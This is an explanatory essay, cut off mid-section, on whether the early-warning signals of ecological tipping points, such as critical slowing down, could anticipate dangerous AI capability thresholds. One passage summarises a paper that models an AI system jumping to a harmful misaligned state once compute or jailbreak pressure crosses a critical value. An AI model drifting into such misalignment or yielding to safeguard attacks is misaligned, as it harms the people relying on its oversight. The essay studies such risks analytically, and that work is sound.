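# Do AI capability thresholds have the dynamics that early-warning theory requires?

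## The question and the background it needs

Early-warning theory, a part of dynamical-systems research, looks for statistical signs of an approaching abrupt change. Ecologists and climate scientists have done much of the applied work, on lakes, fisheries, drylands and past climates. Their standard example is a shallow lake that turns from clear to murky. Before it turns, the lake may recover more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and last longer. Frequent measurements of the water may reveal this while the lake still looks healthy.

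Developers of advanced AI also face the possibility of abrupt change. Their safety policies name levels of dangerous ability, for instance in making weapons or breaking into computer systems, at which stronger safeguards are due, and any new model may be the first to reach one. This raises the question of whether a series of AI models could show signs that a dangerous ability is near, as a lake can before it abruptly changes state. The answer depends on what such a level is. A lake changes state when the processes that kept it stable fail. It is much less obvious that anything similar happens when a new model proves able to write working attack code.

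### How a lake gives warning

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) describes the feedbacks that help keep a lake clear or murky. Underwater plants hold down the sediment and change how nutrients circulate, which keeps the water clear, and clear water helps the plants grow. A clear lake therefore tends to stay clear even when a lot of fertiliser washes into it. A murky lake tends to stay murky because loose sediment swirls up and stops new plants from settling, and the nutrients feed blooms of algae.

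The *state variable* is the quantity that describes the system, here the murkiness of the lake's water or the amount of algae in it. The *control parameter* is the slowly changing outside condition that determines which states are stable, here the supply of nutrients. A *stable state* is a value to which the system returns after a small disturbance. The *restoring force* is the tendency that brings it back, which in a clear lake comes largely from the plants. *Noise* is the ongoing series of small disturbances, such as storms and warm weeks.

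Dakos pictures this as a ball in a landscape of valleys and hills. The ball's position is the system's state, each valley bottom is a stable state, and noise keeps knocking the ball a little way up the side. As nutrients build up, the clear-water valley shrinks and flattens, and the ball rolls back more slowly after each knock. At some nutrient level, the bottom of the valley meets the hilltop that separated it from the murky valley. Both vanish, and the ball rolls away. Mathematicians call that meeting a *fold bifurcation*. It is one kind of *tipping point*, a threshold that is set by the system's own dynamics and not chosen by researchers.

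The *recovery rate* is the speed at which the ball returns. Its fall towards zero as the system approaches the fold is called *critical slowing down*, and early warning depends on it. A lake that recovers slowly is still affected by last week's disturbance when this week's arrives, so the effects accumulate and the variance of the measurements rises. Each measurement also becomes more similar to the one before it, which means that their *autocorrelation* rises. An *early-warning signal* is a change of this kind in the data, and researchers can compute it without a working model of the lake.

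*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), a review of the field, also treats *time-scale separation* as a core requirement. The lake must recover from disturbances much faster than the nutrients build up, and researchers must sample often enough to catch the recoveries.

Once the lake has turned murky, reducing nutrients to just below the level at which it turned does not clear the water, because feedbacks now sustain the murky state. Nutrients have to fall further. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. Dakos contrasts it with an elastic band, which stretches smoothly when pulled and regains its shape afterwards. Between these cases he places a response that is steep around a threshold but still continuous and reversible. This intermediate case matters for AI because a steep rise in a test score is easy to mistake for a tipping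 point.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a real lake. The researchers forced the change with predators instead of nutrients, adding 42 largemouth bass in stages to a lake that initially held 39 adults. Over three summers they measured chlorophyll, which indicates algae, as often as every five minutes, and compared the record with that of an untouched lake nearby. Variance rose and recovery slowed more than a year before the food web had finished changing, but after the change had begun. The researchers describe the conditions as ideal because the forcing was slow, the sampling was frequent and they had a comparison lake.

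O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) ran a less favourable and probably more typical test in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They used long-term records from nine lakes, with plant and animal plankton counted separately in each. Only four of the eighteen cases looked like the fold-type change for which the theory holds, and most of the indicators did no better than chance. Even among lakes, then, the theory applies to some systems and not others, and researchers have to check which.

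### Frontier models, scale and capability thresholds

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Most are large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, such a model begins as a mathematical function filled with random numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts billions or trillions of them until the predictions improve. Developers do not write in facts or skills, and they find out what the model can do by testing it afterwards.

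*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Scale* covers compute, parameters and data, which developers tend to increase together. Regulators use compute as a rough proxy for danger. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, which a later administration revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

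A *model generation* is one of a developer's successive frontier models, each of which usually gets its own training run. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, are different generations. Two runs with the same recipe can also end differently because they start from different random numbers. Researchers call that starting choice the *seed*.

As scale rises, models' text prediction improves smoothly and fairly predictably, but individual skills can appear to improve abruptly. CSET gives the example of adding three-digit numbers, which models did poorly up to a certain scale and then, by the usual score, suddenly did well. An *emergent ability* is one that is near chance in smaller models and well above chance in larger ones. If addition can improve that suddenly, hacking might too, which is much of the reason for wanting a warning.

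A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks with such thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats them as rules for accepting risk, under which a developer may go ahead with a model below the threshold but needs adequate safety measures to go ahead with one above it.

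For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it would give a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject, enough extra help to discover valuable new security holes and automate attacks on them. This definition describes what a person could do with the model, and it doesn't include a value at which the model settles or a force that keeps it there.

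The threshold therefore appears to be a *chosen boundary*, a line that people set on a measured quantity based on the risk or harm they will accept, as scientists do when they propose planetary boundaries for the Earth system. A chosen boundary can still lie near a tipping point that exists independently of the choice. A water authority might set its nutrient limit just short of a lake's tipping point, for example, and a developer's threshold could, in principle, also lie close to a real change in the dynamics.

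### Two meanings of "early warning"

In ecology, an early warning usually means a change in a system's dynamics that comes before a tipping point. A lake, for example, recovers more slowly from disturbances before it tips, and the slowing shows in the data. In AI safety, the phrase more often means a test result that arrives in time to act, such as a score showing that a model is close to a threshold while its developer is still preparing safeguards. A fuel gauge gives this second kind of warning. A fuel tank has no tipping point, but the gauge works because the driver can read how much fuel is left and knows roughly how fast it is being used.

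A precursor can exist without giving a timely warning. This seems to be true of honey bee colonies, judging by the title of a 2026 study of colony collapse, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give a general reason, which is that slowing down indicates a loss of stability but not when the change will come or what it will look like.

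Lake researchers have also acted on early-warning signals. The University of Virginia reported that its environmental scientist Michael Pace and his team gradually fertilised a lake and stopped once their measurements passed preset limits. The signals came more than two weeks before the algal bloom. After the team stopped, the algae fell back to about the level of an unfertilised lake, while a lake they kept fertilising developed a large bloom. *Time scale of resilience loss* describes a similar experiment, in which rising autocorrelation prompted the researchers to stop fertilising.

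Even if series of AI models have no precursor like the lake's, developers can still get warning from tests, provided that they test often enough and leave enough margin. But they would need some other reason to believe that the margin is wide enough, since they could not infer it from a general theory of slowing down.

### The argument to be tested

For a series of AI models to give the warning that a lake gives, five things have to be true.

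1. There is a state variable, some measurable quantity of the AI system, that has a stable state.
2. A control parameter, most plausibly scale, changes slowly compared with the speed at which the system recovers.
3. Noise disturbs the state, and the state recovers.
4. Crossing the capability threshold is the loss of that stable state.
5. The series of measurements is long and clean enough to show the recovery slowing down.

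If all five premises hold, the differences between successive models should grow and persist as a dangerous ability approaches, and a careful observer could anticipate it without knowing why it was coming. If there is no stable state, or if the threshold has nothing to do with losing one, the theory does not apply and better data will not help. If only the fifth premise fails, the theory applies but nobody can use it yet, though cheaper or more frequent measurement might change that.

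That fifth premise already looks hard to meet. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest using at least 30 to 50 observations in each stretch of data to estimate variance or autocorrelation, and an analyst needs many overlapping stretches to see a trend in either. One published table of frontier models has five entries covering about two years.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) comes close to stating the core of the argument. In its model, an AI system has a safe stable state as long as a control parameter stays below a critical value. Above that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant, harmful one. The state might be some internal property of the system or its degree of misalignment (how far its behaviour departs from what its developers intended). The control parameter might be compute, data or the intensity of attempts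 to break the system's safeguards.

Perrier assumes these dynamics without offering data for them, and he says the identity of the control parameter is open to debate. He also uses the model for a different purpose, to relate the chance of a crossing to the chance of extreme harm. His control parameter is a random quantity that may fall on either side of the critical value, whereas early-warning theory requires one that drifts slowly towards it. The paper shows that the argument can be formulated for AI, but whether any actual series of models fits it remains open.

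Engineered systems can have the dynamics that early-warning theory requires, so the fact that people build AI systems does not rule them out. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) found in *Early warning signals for loss of control* that slowing down can reveal approaching instability in engineered feedback systems, including aircraft and autonomous robots. "Loss of control" there means physical instability, not an AI system escaping human oversight. These machines have a stable state because a controller keeps measuring and correcting errors. Applying the result to capability thresholds would require identifying what makes similar corrections from one model to the next.

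AI can also be part of a system that tips when something else in the system has the stable state. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) treats human skill as the state variable and AI capability as the control parameter. People keep their skills by practising and lose them by handing the work to AI. In the simulations, average skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80 of human expert level, and drops to about 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90.

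Little evidence supports those numbers. Park and colleagues fit the model to a single observed decline in each of four fields of work, which they admit leaves no data for testing the fit. The larger data set, school mathematics scores from 15 countries, uses internet adoption in place of AI. Their table of five frontier models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, serves only to place AI on the capability axis. Still, the model is a useful reminder that people's dependence on AI could have a tipping point even if the AI models themselves do not.

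The rival view is that a capability threshold is just a level of task success. Each new model does somewhat better on the relevant tasks until one passes the line the developer drew. Nothing held the earlier models below that line, so there is no restoring force to weaken and no slowing of recovery to detect.

The addition example lends this view some support. CSET recounts that Stanford researchers found the models' ability to predict each digit had improved smoothly, and that the jump came from a score that counted only entirely correct answers. CSET cautions that an almost correct answer is often of little use, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for harm, and that researchers devised the smooth measures only after they had seen the jumps. Dangerous abilities can therefore still come as a surprise even if the rival view is right about the dynamics. A real jump would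 not refute the rival view either, because abilities can rise steeply with scale without the loss of any stable state.

All of this concerns change across separately trained models. Within a single training run, each version of the parameters is a slight adjustment of the previous one, so the system's state depends on its past, as a lake's does, and recovery at least has a clear meaning. A new generation of models usually starts from random parameters, although data, methods and staff carry over from one run to the next. It is an open question whether successive models form a single system at all.

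## Fold bifurcations and critical slowing down

A few lines of algebra are enough to derive the lake's warning signal, and the five premises enter at different steps. The derivation shows which properties a series of AI models would need before anyone could expect the same warning from it.

### The recovery rate

The simplest equation with a fold has one state variable, x, and one control parameter, μ:

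dx/dt = μ − x²

The left side is the speed at which x changes. While μ is positive, x can rest at two values, √μ and −√μ. The state at √μ is stable because x falls when it is just above √μ, where x² is larger than μ, and rises when it is just below. The state at −√μ is unstable because the smallest push sends x further away, and once x drops below −√μ, it keeps falling without limit. In the lake, x would be something like water clarity, and extra nutrients would lower μ.

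As μ falls towards zero, the two resting values move together and meet at μ = 0, which is the fold. When μ is negative, there is no resting value, and x falls wherever it starts.

To find the recovery rate, write x as √μ + y, where y is a small deviation from the stable state. Putting this into the equation gives dy/dt = −2√μ·y − y². When y is small, y² is much smaller, and dropping it (*linearisation*) leaves dy/dt = −λy, with recovery rate λ = 2√μ. The deviation then shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt) and loses about 63% of its size in a time of 1/λ. At μ = 1, λ is 2 and this takes 0.5 time units. At μ = 0.04, λ is 0.4 and it takes 2.5. At the fold, λ is zero, so in this approximation the deviation doesn't shrink at all.

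One equation can describe lakes, fisheries and climates because a smooth system that passes steadily through a fold behaves like this equation close to the fold, after a change of variables. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) relies on this mathematical result. Further from the fold, the system may behave differently. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works through a fuller example, dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ, which has two stable states while the control parameter φ lies between about −0.385 and 0.385. The recovery rate in either state is 3x² − 1. It reaches zero at x ≈ ±0.58, where that state disappears and the system has to move to the other one.

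The mathematics of critical slowing down is older than its use as a warning. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* credits Wissel, whose paper dates from 1984, and Strogatz with the result that recovery slows near a broad class of tipping points. By the time Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the work on warning signals in *Nature* in 2009, ecologists had proposed both variance and autocorrelation as signs of the slowing.

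### Adding noise

Nobody can usually push a whole lake and time its return, so the theory relies on noise to do the pushing. Suppose that random disturbances of strength σ keep hitting the system while the restoring force pulls it back at rate λ. The restoring force shrinks the variance V of the deviations at a rate of 2λV, and the noise adds to it at a rate of σ². The variance settles where the two balance, at

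V = σ²/(2λ)

The autocorrelation follows from the decay of a single deviation. After a sampling interval Δt, a fraction e^(−λΔt) of today's deviation is left, and the rest of the new measurement is fresh noise. The correlation between one measurement and the next is therefore

exp(−λΔt)

With Δt = 0.5, the numbers come out as follows.

| μ | Stable state | Recovery rate λ | Recovery time 1/λ | Variance | Autocorrelation |
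|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.25σ² | 0.82 |

Between the first row and the last, the variance rises fivefold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82, and these two increases are the early-warning signal.

The formulas also show how each statistic can mislead. Variance depends on σ, so it rises if the storms get stronger, even if the lake is just as stable. Autocorrelation doesn't depend on σ, which is a good reason to compute both, but it does depend on the sampling interval. If Δt were 10 instead of 0.5, the autocorrelation would be practically zero at μ = 1 and about 0.02 at μ = 0.04, so an analyst would see almost no change. Ashwin and colleagues therefore prefer to use the recovery rate itself, which they estimate as −ln(autocorrelation)/Δt and which doesn't depend on the sampling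 interval.

A climate record from Greenland ice may be a case of this. Earlier researchers had found no classical warning signals before the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. Boers (2018), in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, used the raw data to build a series with one value every five years. In that series, variance and autocorrelation rose before a significant number of the events, mostly in fluctuations lasting 10 to 50 years.

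### Where the premises enter

The equation already assumes the first premise, since there is no λ unless x has a value it returns to. In a random walk, noise pushes a quantity around and nothing pulls it back. Its variance across many copies grows as σ²t without limit, and each value closely resembles the one before. Both statistics look like those of a system approaching a fold, but no threshold is near. Rising variance is therefore evidence of an approaching fold only if there is some other reason to think that a stable state exists.

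The second premise, slow forcing, is needed because the formulas treat μ as fixed while x recovers. Suppose μ falls by 0.01 per time unit. At μ = 1 the fold is 100 time units away and x recovers in 0.5, so treating μ as fixed is reasonable. At μ = 0.04 the fold is 4 units away and recovery takes 2.5. However slow the forcing, recovery close to the fold always takes too long for μ to be treated as fixed. The infinite variance that the formula gives at λ = 0 therefore never appears in practice, and any usable warning has to come from farther from the fold.

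The third premise requires noise, but the noise must be small, or the y² term that the linearisation dropped starts to matter. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1, a typical deviation is 0.05 and the unstable state is 2 away, 40 times as far. At μ = 0.04, a typical deviation is 0.11 and the unstable state is 0.4 away, less than four times as far, so a run of disturbances in that direction could push x past the unstable state before the system reaches the fold.

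The fourth premise is that the threshold of interest is the fold. Suppose that someone decides x must not fall below 0.5. In the table, x reaches 0.5 at μ = 0.25, when the variance has doubled and the autocorrelation is 0.61. Both statistics rise smoothly through that point because they reflect the distance to the fold at μ = 0, not the distance to the chosen limit. If AI capability thresholds are also chosen limits, then even a system with a real fold would give no warning of them, except by coincidence.

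### The rolling-window test

The fifth premise, that the record is long and clean enough, matters when analysts work with data. They don't know μ, λ or σ, and usually have a single record of one system. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) brings together the methods for this situation and illustrates them on simulated ecological data. The usual procedure has four steps.

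1. Remove the trend. The stable state itself moves as μ changes, from 1 to 0.2 in the example above, and that movement is much larger than the fluctuations around it. Analysts fit a smooth curve to the record and keep only the deviations from it.
2. Choose a window, often half the length of the record, and slide it along one measurement at a time.
3. Compute the variance and the autocorrelation of the deviations inside each window.
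4. Measure whether the resulting values rise over time, usually with *Kendall's tau*.

Kendall's tau is the share of all pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. It ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. If five successive windows have variances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 0.8.

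Each step involves a choice that can change the result. A long window averages over periods when the system's stability differed, while a short one gives rough estimates. With 28 measurements in a window, for example, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.18 when the true autocorrelation is 0.37. Detrending with a curve that follows the record too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that the test is meant to detect. *Early warning of climate tipping points from critical slowing down* (Lenton, Livina and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed three climate records and three models of a collapsing Atlantic circulation, varying the detrending method, window length and degree of smoothing to see how much these choices matter.

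*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) describes three problems with tau itself. Nobody knows how high tau must be to infer that a bifurcation is coming. A high value gives no estimate of how far away the bifurcation is. Tau can also be close to 1 when there is no bifurcation, as in the paper's example of a process whose noise gets stronger over time.

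### Tests with a controlled approach to the threshold

The most convincing evidence comes from *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (Dai, Vorselen and colleagues, 2012), which describes experiments on budding yeast grown on sucrose. The cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar its neighbours have released. Cells therefore grow faster in denser populations until they start to compete, and a population that becomes too sparse dies out.

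Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of every culture, such as one part in 750, into fresh medium. This *dilution factor* acts like a death rate and was their control parameter. At each of eight dilution factors, they started cultures at many different densities and watched which survived. This gave them the stable density and the unstable state, which is the critical density below which populations went extinct. As the dilution factor rose, the two densities moved towards each other, and beyond a factor of about 1,600 every population collapsed. The researchers located this fold before they looked for any warning of it.

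They also tested resilience directly by adding a heavy dose of salt for one day. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones went extinct.

To look for the statistical signals, they let at least 46 replicate populations settle at each dilution factor and measured their densities for five days. The standard deviation more than doubled as the populations neared the fold, and it began to climb at a dilution factor of around 1,000, well short of the fold. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose more than fourfold, partly because the mean density was falling. The autocorrelation time, which corresponds to 1/λ above, rose from under two days to more than a week. Skewness, a measure of how lopsided the fluctuations are, had been proposed as a signal by other researchers, but it didn't change systematically. *Systematic analysis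 and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* later reproduced the results from the same data.

These numbers fit the theory well, but the experiment's design guaranteed several of the theory's premises. Dai and colleagues held each dilution factor constant, so the control parameter never moved while a population was recovering. They also used replicates in place of the long record, with at least 230 measurements for each condition. The experiment therefore shows that populations close to a fold differ measurably from populations far from it. An observer who followed one population towards collapse would have had much less evidence.

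Critical slowing down can also precede a *transcritical bifurcation*, in which a population dwindles to zero without a sudden jump, because the recovery rate falls to zero there as well. Dai and colleagues point out that an earlier laboratory study, which measured warning signals in water fleas in a deteriorating environment, probably involved this kind of bifurcation.

Carpenter and colleagues added largemouth bass to a lake and took measurements while the forcing was changing, which is closer to the conditions in which a warning would be useful. They computed their statistics over a rolling 28-day window of daily chlorophyll readings from that lake and an undisturbed neighbour. In the three years before the experiment, chlorophyll had varied slightly less in the manipulated lake than in the neighbour. In 2009 the added bass set off a burst of breeding that left about 1,280 young. Variance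 was then high for most of that summer and into the next. For about a month in 2009, and again until late July 2010, autocorrelation was close to one and the estimated recovery rate was close to zero. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar chlorophyll and similar numbers of small fish.

Carpenter and colleagues could rule out weather as the cause, since it would have affected both lakes. But they manipulated only one lake and say they do not know the mechanism behind the change, so nobody can check the signals against a fold at a known position, as was possible with the yeast. They see not knowing the mechanism as a strength, because it suggests that the indicators work even when the form of the change is unknown. It also leaves open whether the lake passed through a fold at all.

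### Field records and the prosecutor's fallacy

Outside experiments, researchers have mostly tested the signals on records of systems that had already changed. *Resilience and Resource Management* describes a well-known 2008 study in which Dakos and colleagues analysed eight ancient climate shifts reconstructed from geological records. Dai and colleagues count it among the studies that found signals before a transition.

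Boettiger and Hastings (2012) argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks. The fallacy's name comes from *People v. Collins*, a 1968 California case in which the prosecution's expert calculated that a randomly chosen person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the witness's description. The lower courts convicted the defendant, who matched it. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so a small chance that any one innocent person matches doesn't imply a small chance that a matching person is innocent. The California Supreme Court reversed the verdict.

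The equivalent mistake with tipping points is to pick systems because they collapsed, find a warning signal in their records, and take it as evidence of an approaching fold. Some systems collapse by chance alone. To see what their records look like, Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that, like the yeast, dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept every parameter constant, so the population never approached a fold and its restoring force never weakened. It still collapsed in 266 runs, and they applied the rolling-window test to the stretch just before each collapse.

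Many of the 266 collapsed runs had significantly higher values of tau, for both variance and autocorrelation, than runs of the same system that hadn't collapsed. This is because a chance collapse needs a string of disturbances in the same direction. During such a string, each value lies close to the last and all of them lie far from the average, so autocorrelation and variance both rise even though recovery hasn't slowed.

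Boettiger and Hastings argue that the warnings were misleading even though these populations did collapse. They say that when a forecaster would have issued the warning, the population was still under a strong pull back to its stable state and would probably have recovered. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to large chance deviations that don't end in a collapse, which can be just as misleading.

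Two remedies came out of the same simulations. One is to fit an explicit model of a system approaching a fold. Boettiger and Hastings did this for all 266 runs and got no false detections, although they warn that the method could still produce them. The other is replication. Experimenters who can report on every copy of a system, including those that didn't collapse, avoid selection bias, so the yeast result is stronger evidence than a larger number of historical cases would be.

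The lake study by O'Brien and colleagues avoided the selection problem by including lakes that hadn't changed. It used 44 series from cases that the researchers had classed as critical transitions and 242 from cases that they hadn't. The second group matters because a signal that caught 80% of the real transitions and gave a false alarm in 20% of the other series would produce about 35 correct alarms and 48 false ones on these data.

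O'Brien and colleagues also favored the indicators in how they processed the data. They tried four options for removing trends (including leaving them in), combined with four for removing seasonal patterns, and chose the combinations that predicted best in the lakes that did tip. Most of the indicators still did no better than chance. Combining several species into one indicator helped a little, and a machine-learning classifier did poorly. The four cases that qualified as critical transitions came from four different lakes, so in each of these only the plant plankton or only the animal plankton met the criteria. Whether a lake appeared to have tipped could therefore depend on which quantity the researchers took as the state variable.

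The records before each change were 9 to 30 years long, with a median of 17, so the data may have been too sparse to reveal some signals that were there. O'Brien and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that predictive ecology should move away from the concept of critical transitions and develop methods that don't depend on a bifurcation.

### What newer methods add

Some researchers have recently tried to predict when the change will come, others have tried to reduce false alarms, and others have applied neural networks to the problem.

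Ashwin and colleagues examine a way to forecast when the fold will occur. In the simple equation λ² equals 4μ, so if μ falls at a steady speed, λ² falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the fold. Suppose the recovery rate λ is 2 at time 0 and 1.41 at time 50. Its square has dropped from 4 to 2, and extending that line to zero puts the fold at time 100, which is correct. Extending a straight line through λ itself would wrongly put it at about time 171.

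The forecast is good only if the trend continues, and Ashwin and colleagues show how it can fail. The forcing may reverse, the system may still be too far from the fold for the simple equation to hold, or the part of the system that recovers most slowly now may not be the part that eventually fails. They also describe a case where a slow system tips and drives a second, faster one over its own threshold. Warnings for the second system then appear only while the first is collapsing, which may be far too late for anyone planning on the timescale of the original forcing.

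Masuda's method addresses false alarms. Near a fold, the variance is σ²/(4√μ), where μ is the remaining distance to the fold, so it rises more and more steeply as μ shrinks. At each step, the program fits both a curve of this form and a straight line to the variance, and it raises an alarm only after the curve has fitted clearly better three times in a row. The fitted curve also gives an estimate of where the fold lies.

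In 100 simulated runs of a system with two stable states, the alarm always came before the fold, but the predictions of the fold's position were less reliable. In one run the alarm came at a control value of 2.70 and the predicted fold was at 3.19, against a true value of 3.08. In the runs with the earliest alarms, the predicted value was well below the true one. Masuda gave the method 100 measurements at each of up to 50 values of the control parameter, and assumed that the system had settled at each value before the measurements began.

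*Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) tracks how badly a small set of simple decaying patterns reproduces a system's behaviour, an error expected to grow as a tipping point approaches. The paper extends the method to systems that tip because conditions change too fast by adding the record of the forcing to the data. In those systems, variance and autocorrelation rose whether or not the system went on to tip. The extension works only if analysts know what the forcing is and have measured it.

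*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious of these methods, a neural network trained on about a million simulated tasks. Each simulated system contained a fold or one of two other bifurcations, hidden among other noisy variables, and the network learned to estimate how far away the bifurcation was. On 14 further systems, some simulated and some from real records, including epileptic seizures and a power-grid blackout, it gave earlier and more accurate warnings than variance, autocorrelation and several other learned methods. According to the paper, the classical indicators assume a system near equilibrium, stable statistical properties, long records and a simple bifurcation, and the network performs better than the older methods when some of these assumptions fail.

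The method still depends on a critical point. Sevinchan and colleagues define the network's estimate as the remaining distance between the control parameter and its critical value, and every simulated system the network learned from had such a value. Someone could feed the network the test scores of successive AI models and get a distance back, but the number would be meaningless unless those models had a critical value to approach.

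## Abrupt changes that early-warning signals miss

Early-warning signals come from a stable state that is weakening, but a system can also change abruptly without this weakening. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways to tip. A system can pass a bifurcation such as the fold, noise can knock it out of its stable state, or conditions can change too fast for it to keep up.

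Researchers tipped one simple climate model in three ways. The model tracks a planet's average surface temperature. Ice reflects sunlight, so a planet that gets cold enough keeps cooling. The model tipped when the researchers slowly dimmed the sunlight until the warm state vanished, when they held conditions constant and added noise, and when they rapidly changed how strongly the planet reflects sunlight, without any noise.

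Two other kinds of change can look just as abrupt. A system can switch to a different state when that state becomes the better one, and a quantity can rise steeply but smoothly without any state disappearing.

### Jumps caused by noise

In the fold equation, dx/dt = μ − x², the stable state at μ = 1 is 1 and the unstable state is −1. If μ stays at 1, the recovery rate stays at 2, but a long enough run of disturbances in one direction can still carry x past −1, after which it keeps falling. A standard approximation by the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives the average wait for such a jump as π·exp(8/(3σ²)) time units, which is about 135,000 when the noise strength σ is 0.5 and about 725 when it is 0.7.

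When random disturbances of constant strength cause a jump, variance and autocorrelation stay flat and the jump comes at a random moment. Both may rise just before the jump, as in the chance collapses that Boettiger and Hastings simulated, but only because the disturbances happen to push in the same direction. Ashwin and colleagues accept the view that such jumps are intrinsically unpredictable.

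If the noise level σ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the variance roughly doubles and the autocorrelation doesn't change. The restoring force is as strong as before, but the higher variance reflects a real increase in danger, because the average wait for a transition is almost 200 times shorter.

Fang and colleagues suggest looking for other signs, including *flickering*, in which noise moves the system back and forth between two stable states. Flickering requires that the system can return to the state it left, so a population that dies out the first time it falls below its critical size does not flicker.

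### Conditions that change too fast

Ashwin and colleagues illustrate *rate-induced tipping* with a version of the fold equation in which the valley slides sideways at a constant speed r without changing shape. With μ = 1, the valley bottom and the hilltop stay 2 apart, and if the valley stopped at any moment, the ball would recover at the usual rate of 2.

When the valley moves at speed r, the ball trails the bottom by 1 − √(1 − r), which is 0.29 at r = 0.5 and 0.68 at r = 0.9. The side of the valley is steepest halfway to the hilltop, where it pushes the ball at a speed of 1. If the valley moves faster than that, the ball can't keep up and slips over the hilltop, even though the valley is as deep as before.

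The climate model behaves similarly. The researchers smoothly changed the planet's reflectivity settings from one set of values to another, chosen so that the stable and unstable temperatures never met. With the speed setting at 0.18 per year, the temperature left its stable value and later returned, but at 0.19 it never returned.

An abrupt change doesn't require a second stable state either. In another of the paper's examples, the system has a single stable state that attracts it from any starting point, and a fast enough change still pushes it far from that state.

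Sources disagree about how variance and autocorrelation behave in these cases. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, write that neither rate-induced nor noise-induced tipping produces critical slowing down. The sliding valley is a counterexample for rate-induced tipping. The ball trails behind the bottom of the valley, where the restoring force responds less to a small push, so it returns to its trailing position more slowly, at a rate of 2√(1 − r). At r = 0.9 the rate is 0.63, compared with 2 in a valley at rest, and the variance is about three times as large. Ashwin and colleagues expect the usual methods to work when the drift is steady, as it is here, but see no reason to expect useful predictions from them in general.

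Even when the signals appear, they may come too late or appear when no tipping follows. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, added noise to a drifting fold equation and found that variance and autocorrelation rose some time after the drift was fastest. In the simulations by Nathaniel and colleagues, both statistics also rose in runs that did not tip, so an observer measuring only the fluctuations could not have told which runs would recover.

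### A switch to the better state

Water and ice are equally stable at 0 °C. Below that temperature ice is more stable, but water can stay liquid, or *supercooled*, until something starts the freezing. Physicists call freezing a *first-order transition*, and they call a state *metastable* if it persists after another has become more stable. In the landscape picture, the two valleys are equally deep at 0 °C, and the ice valley is deeper at lower temperatures.

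How quickly the ball recovers from a small push depends only on the shape of the valley it is in, not on whether another valley is deeper. Liquid water therefore need not recover more slowly from small disturbances when ice becomes the more stable state.

Fang and colleagues use the two-state equation dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ. Suppose the system starts in the left-hand state, where x is negative, and φ slowly rises, which favours the right-hand state. The two valleys are equally deep at φ = 0, and the left-hand valley vanishes in a fold at φ ≈ 0.385. The recovery rate in the left-hand valley falls from 2.6 at φ = −0.2 to 2.0 at φ = 0, 1.3 at φ = 0.2 and 0.2 at φ = 0.38.

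If the system switches when the two valleys are equally deep, its recovery rate has declined only gently and is still far from zero. The variance has risen by about 28% since φ = −0.2, and no statistic marks the point at which the right-hand valley became the deeper one. If the system stays in the left-hand valley until that valley disappears, it passes through an ordinary fold and shows the full slowing down. The same system can give a clear warning or almost none, depending on when it switches.

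Weak noise is unlikely to make a system with one variable switch promptly, because it has to push the whole system over the barrier. In a system spread out in space, a small region can switch first and then grow, as when an ice crystal forms in water or falls into it, so the whole system doesn't have to cross the barrier at once. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, call the point where the two wells are equally deep the *Maxwell point*, and list a switch there among the abrupt changes that critical slowing down does not precede.

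### A steep response

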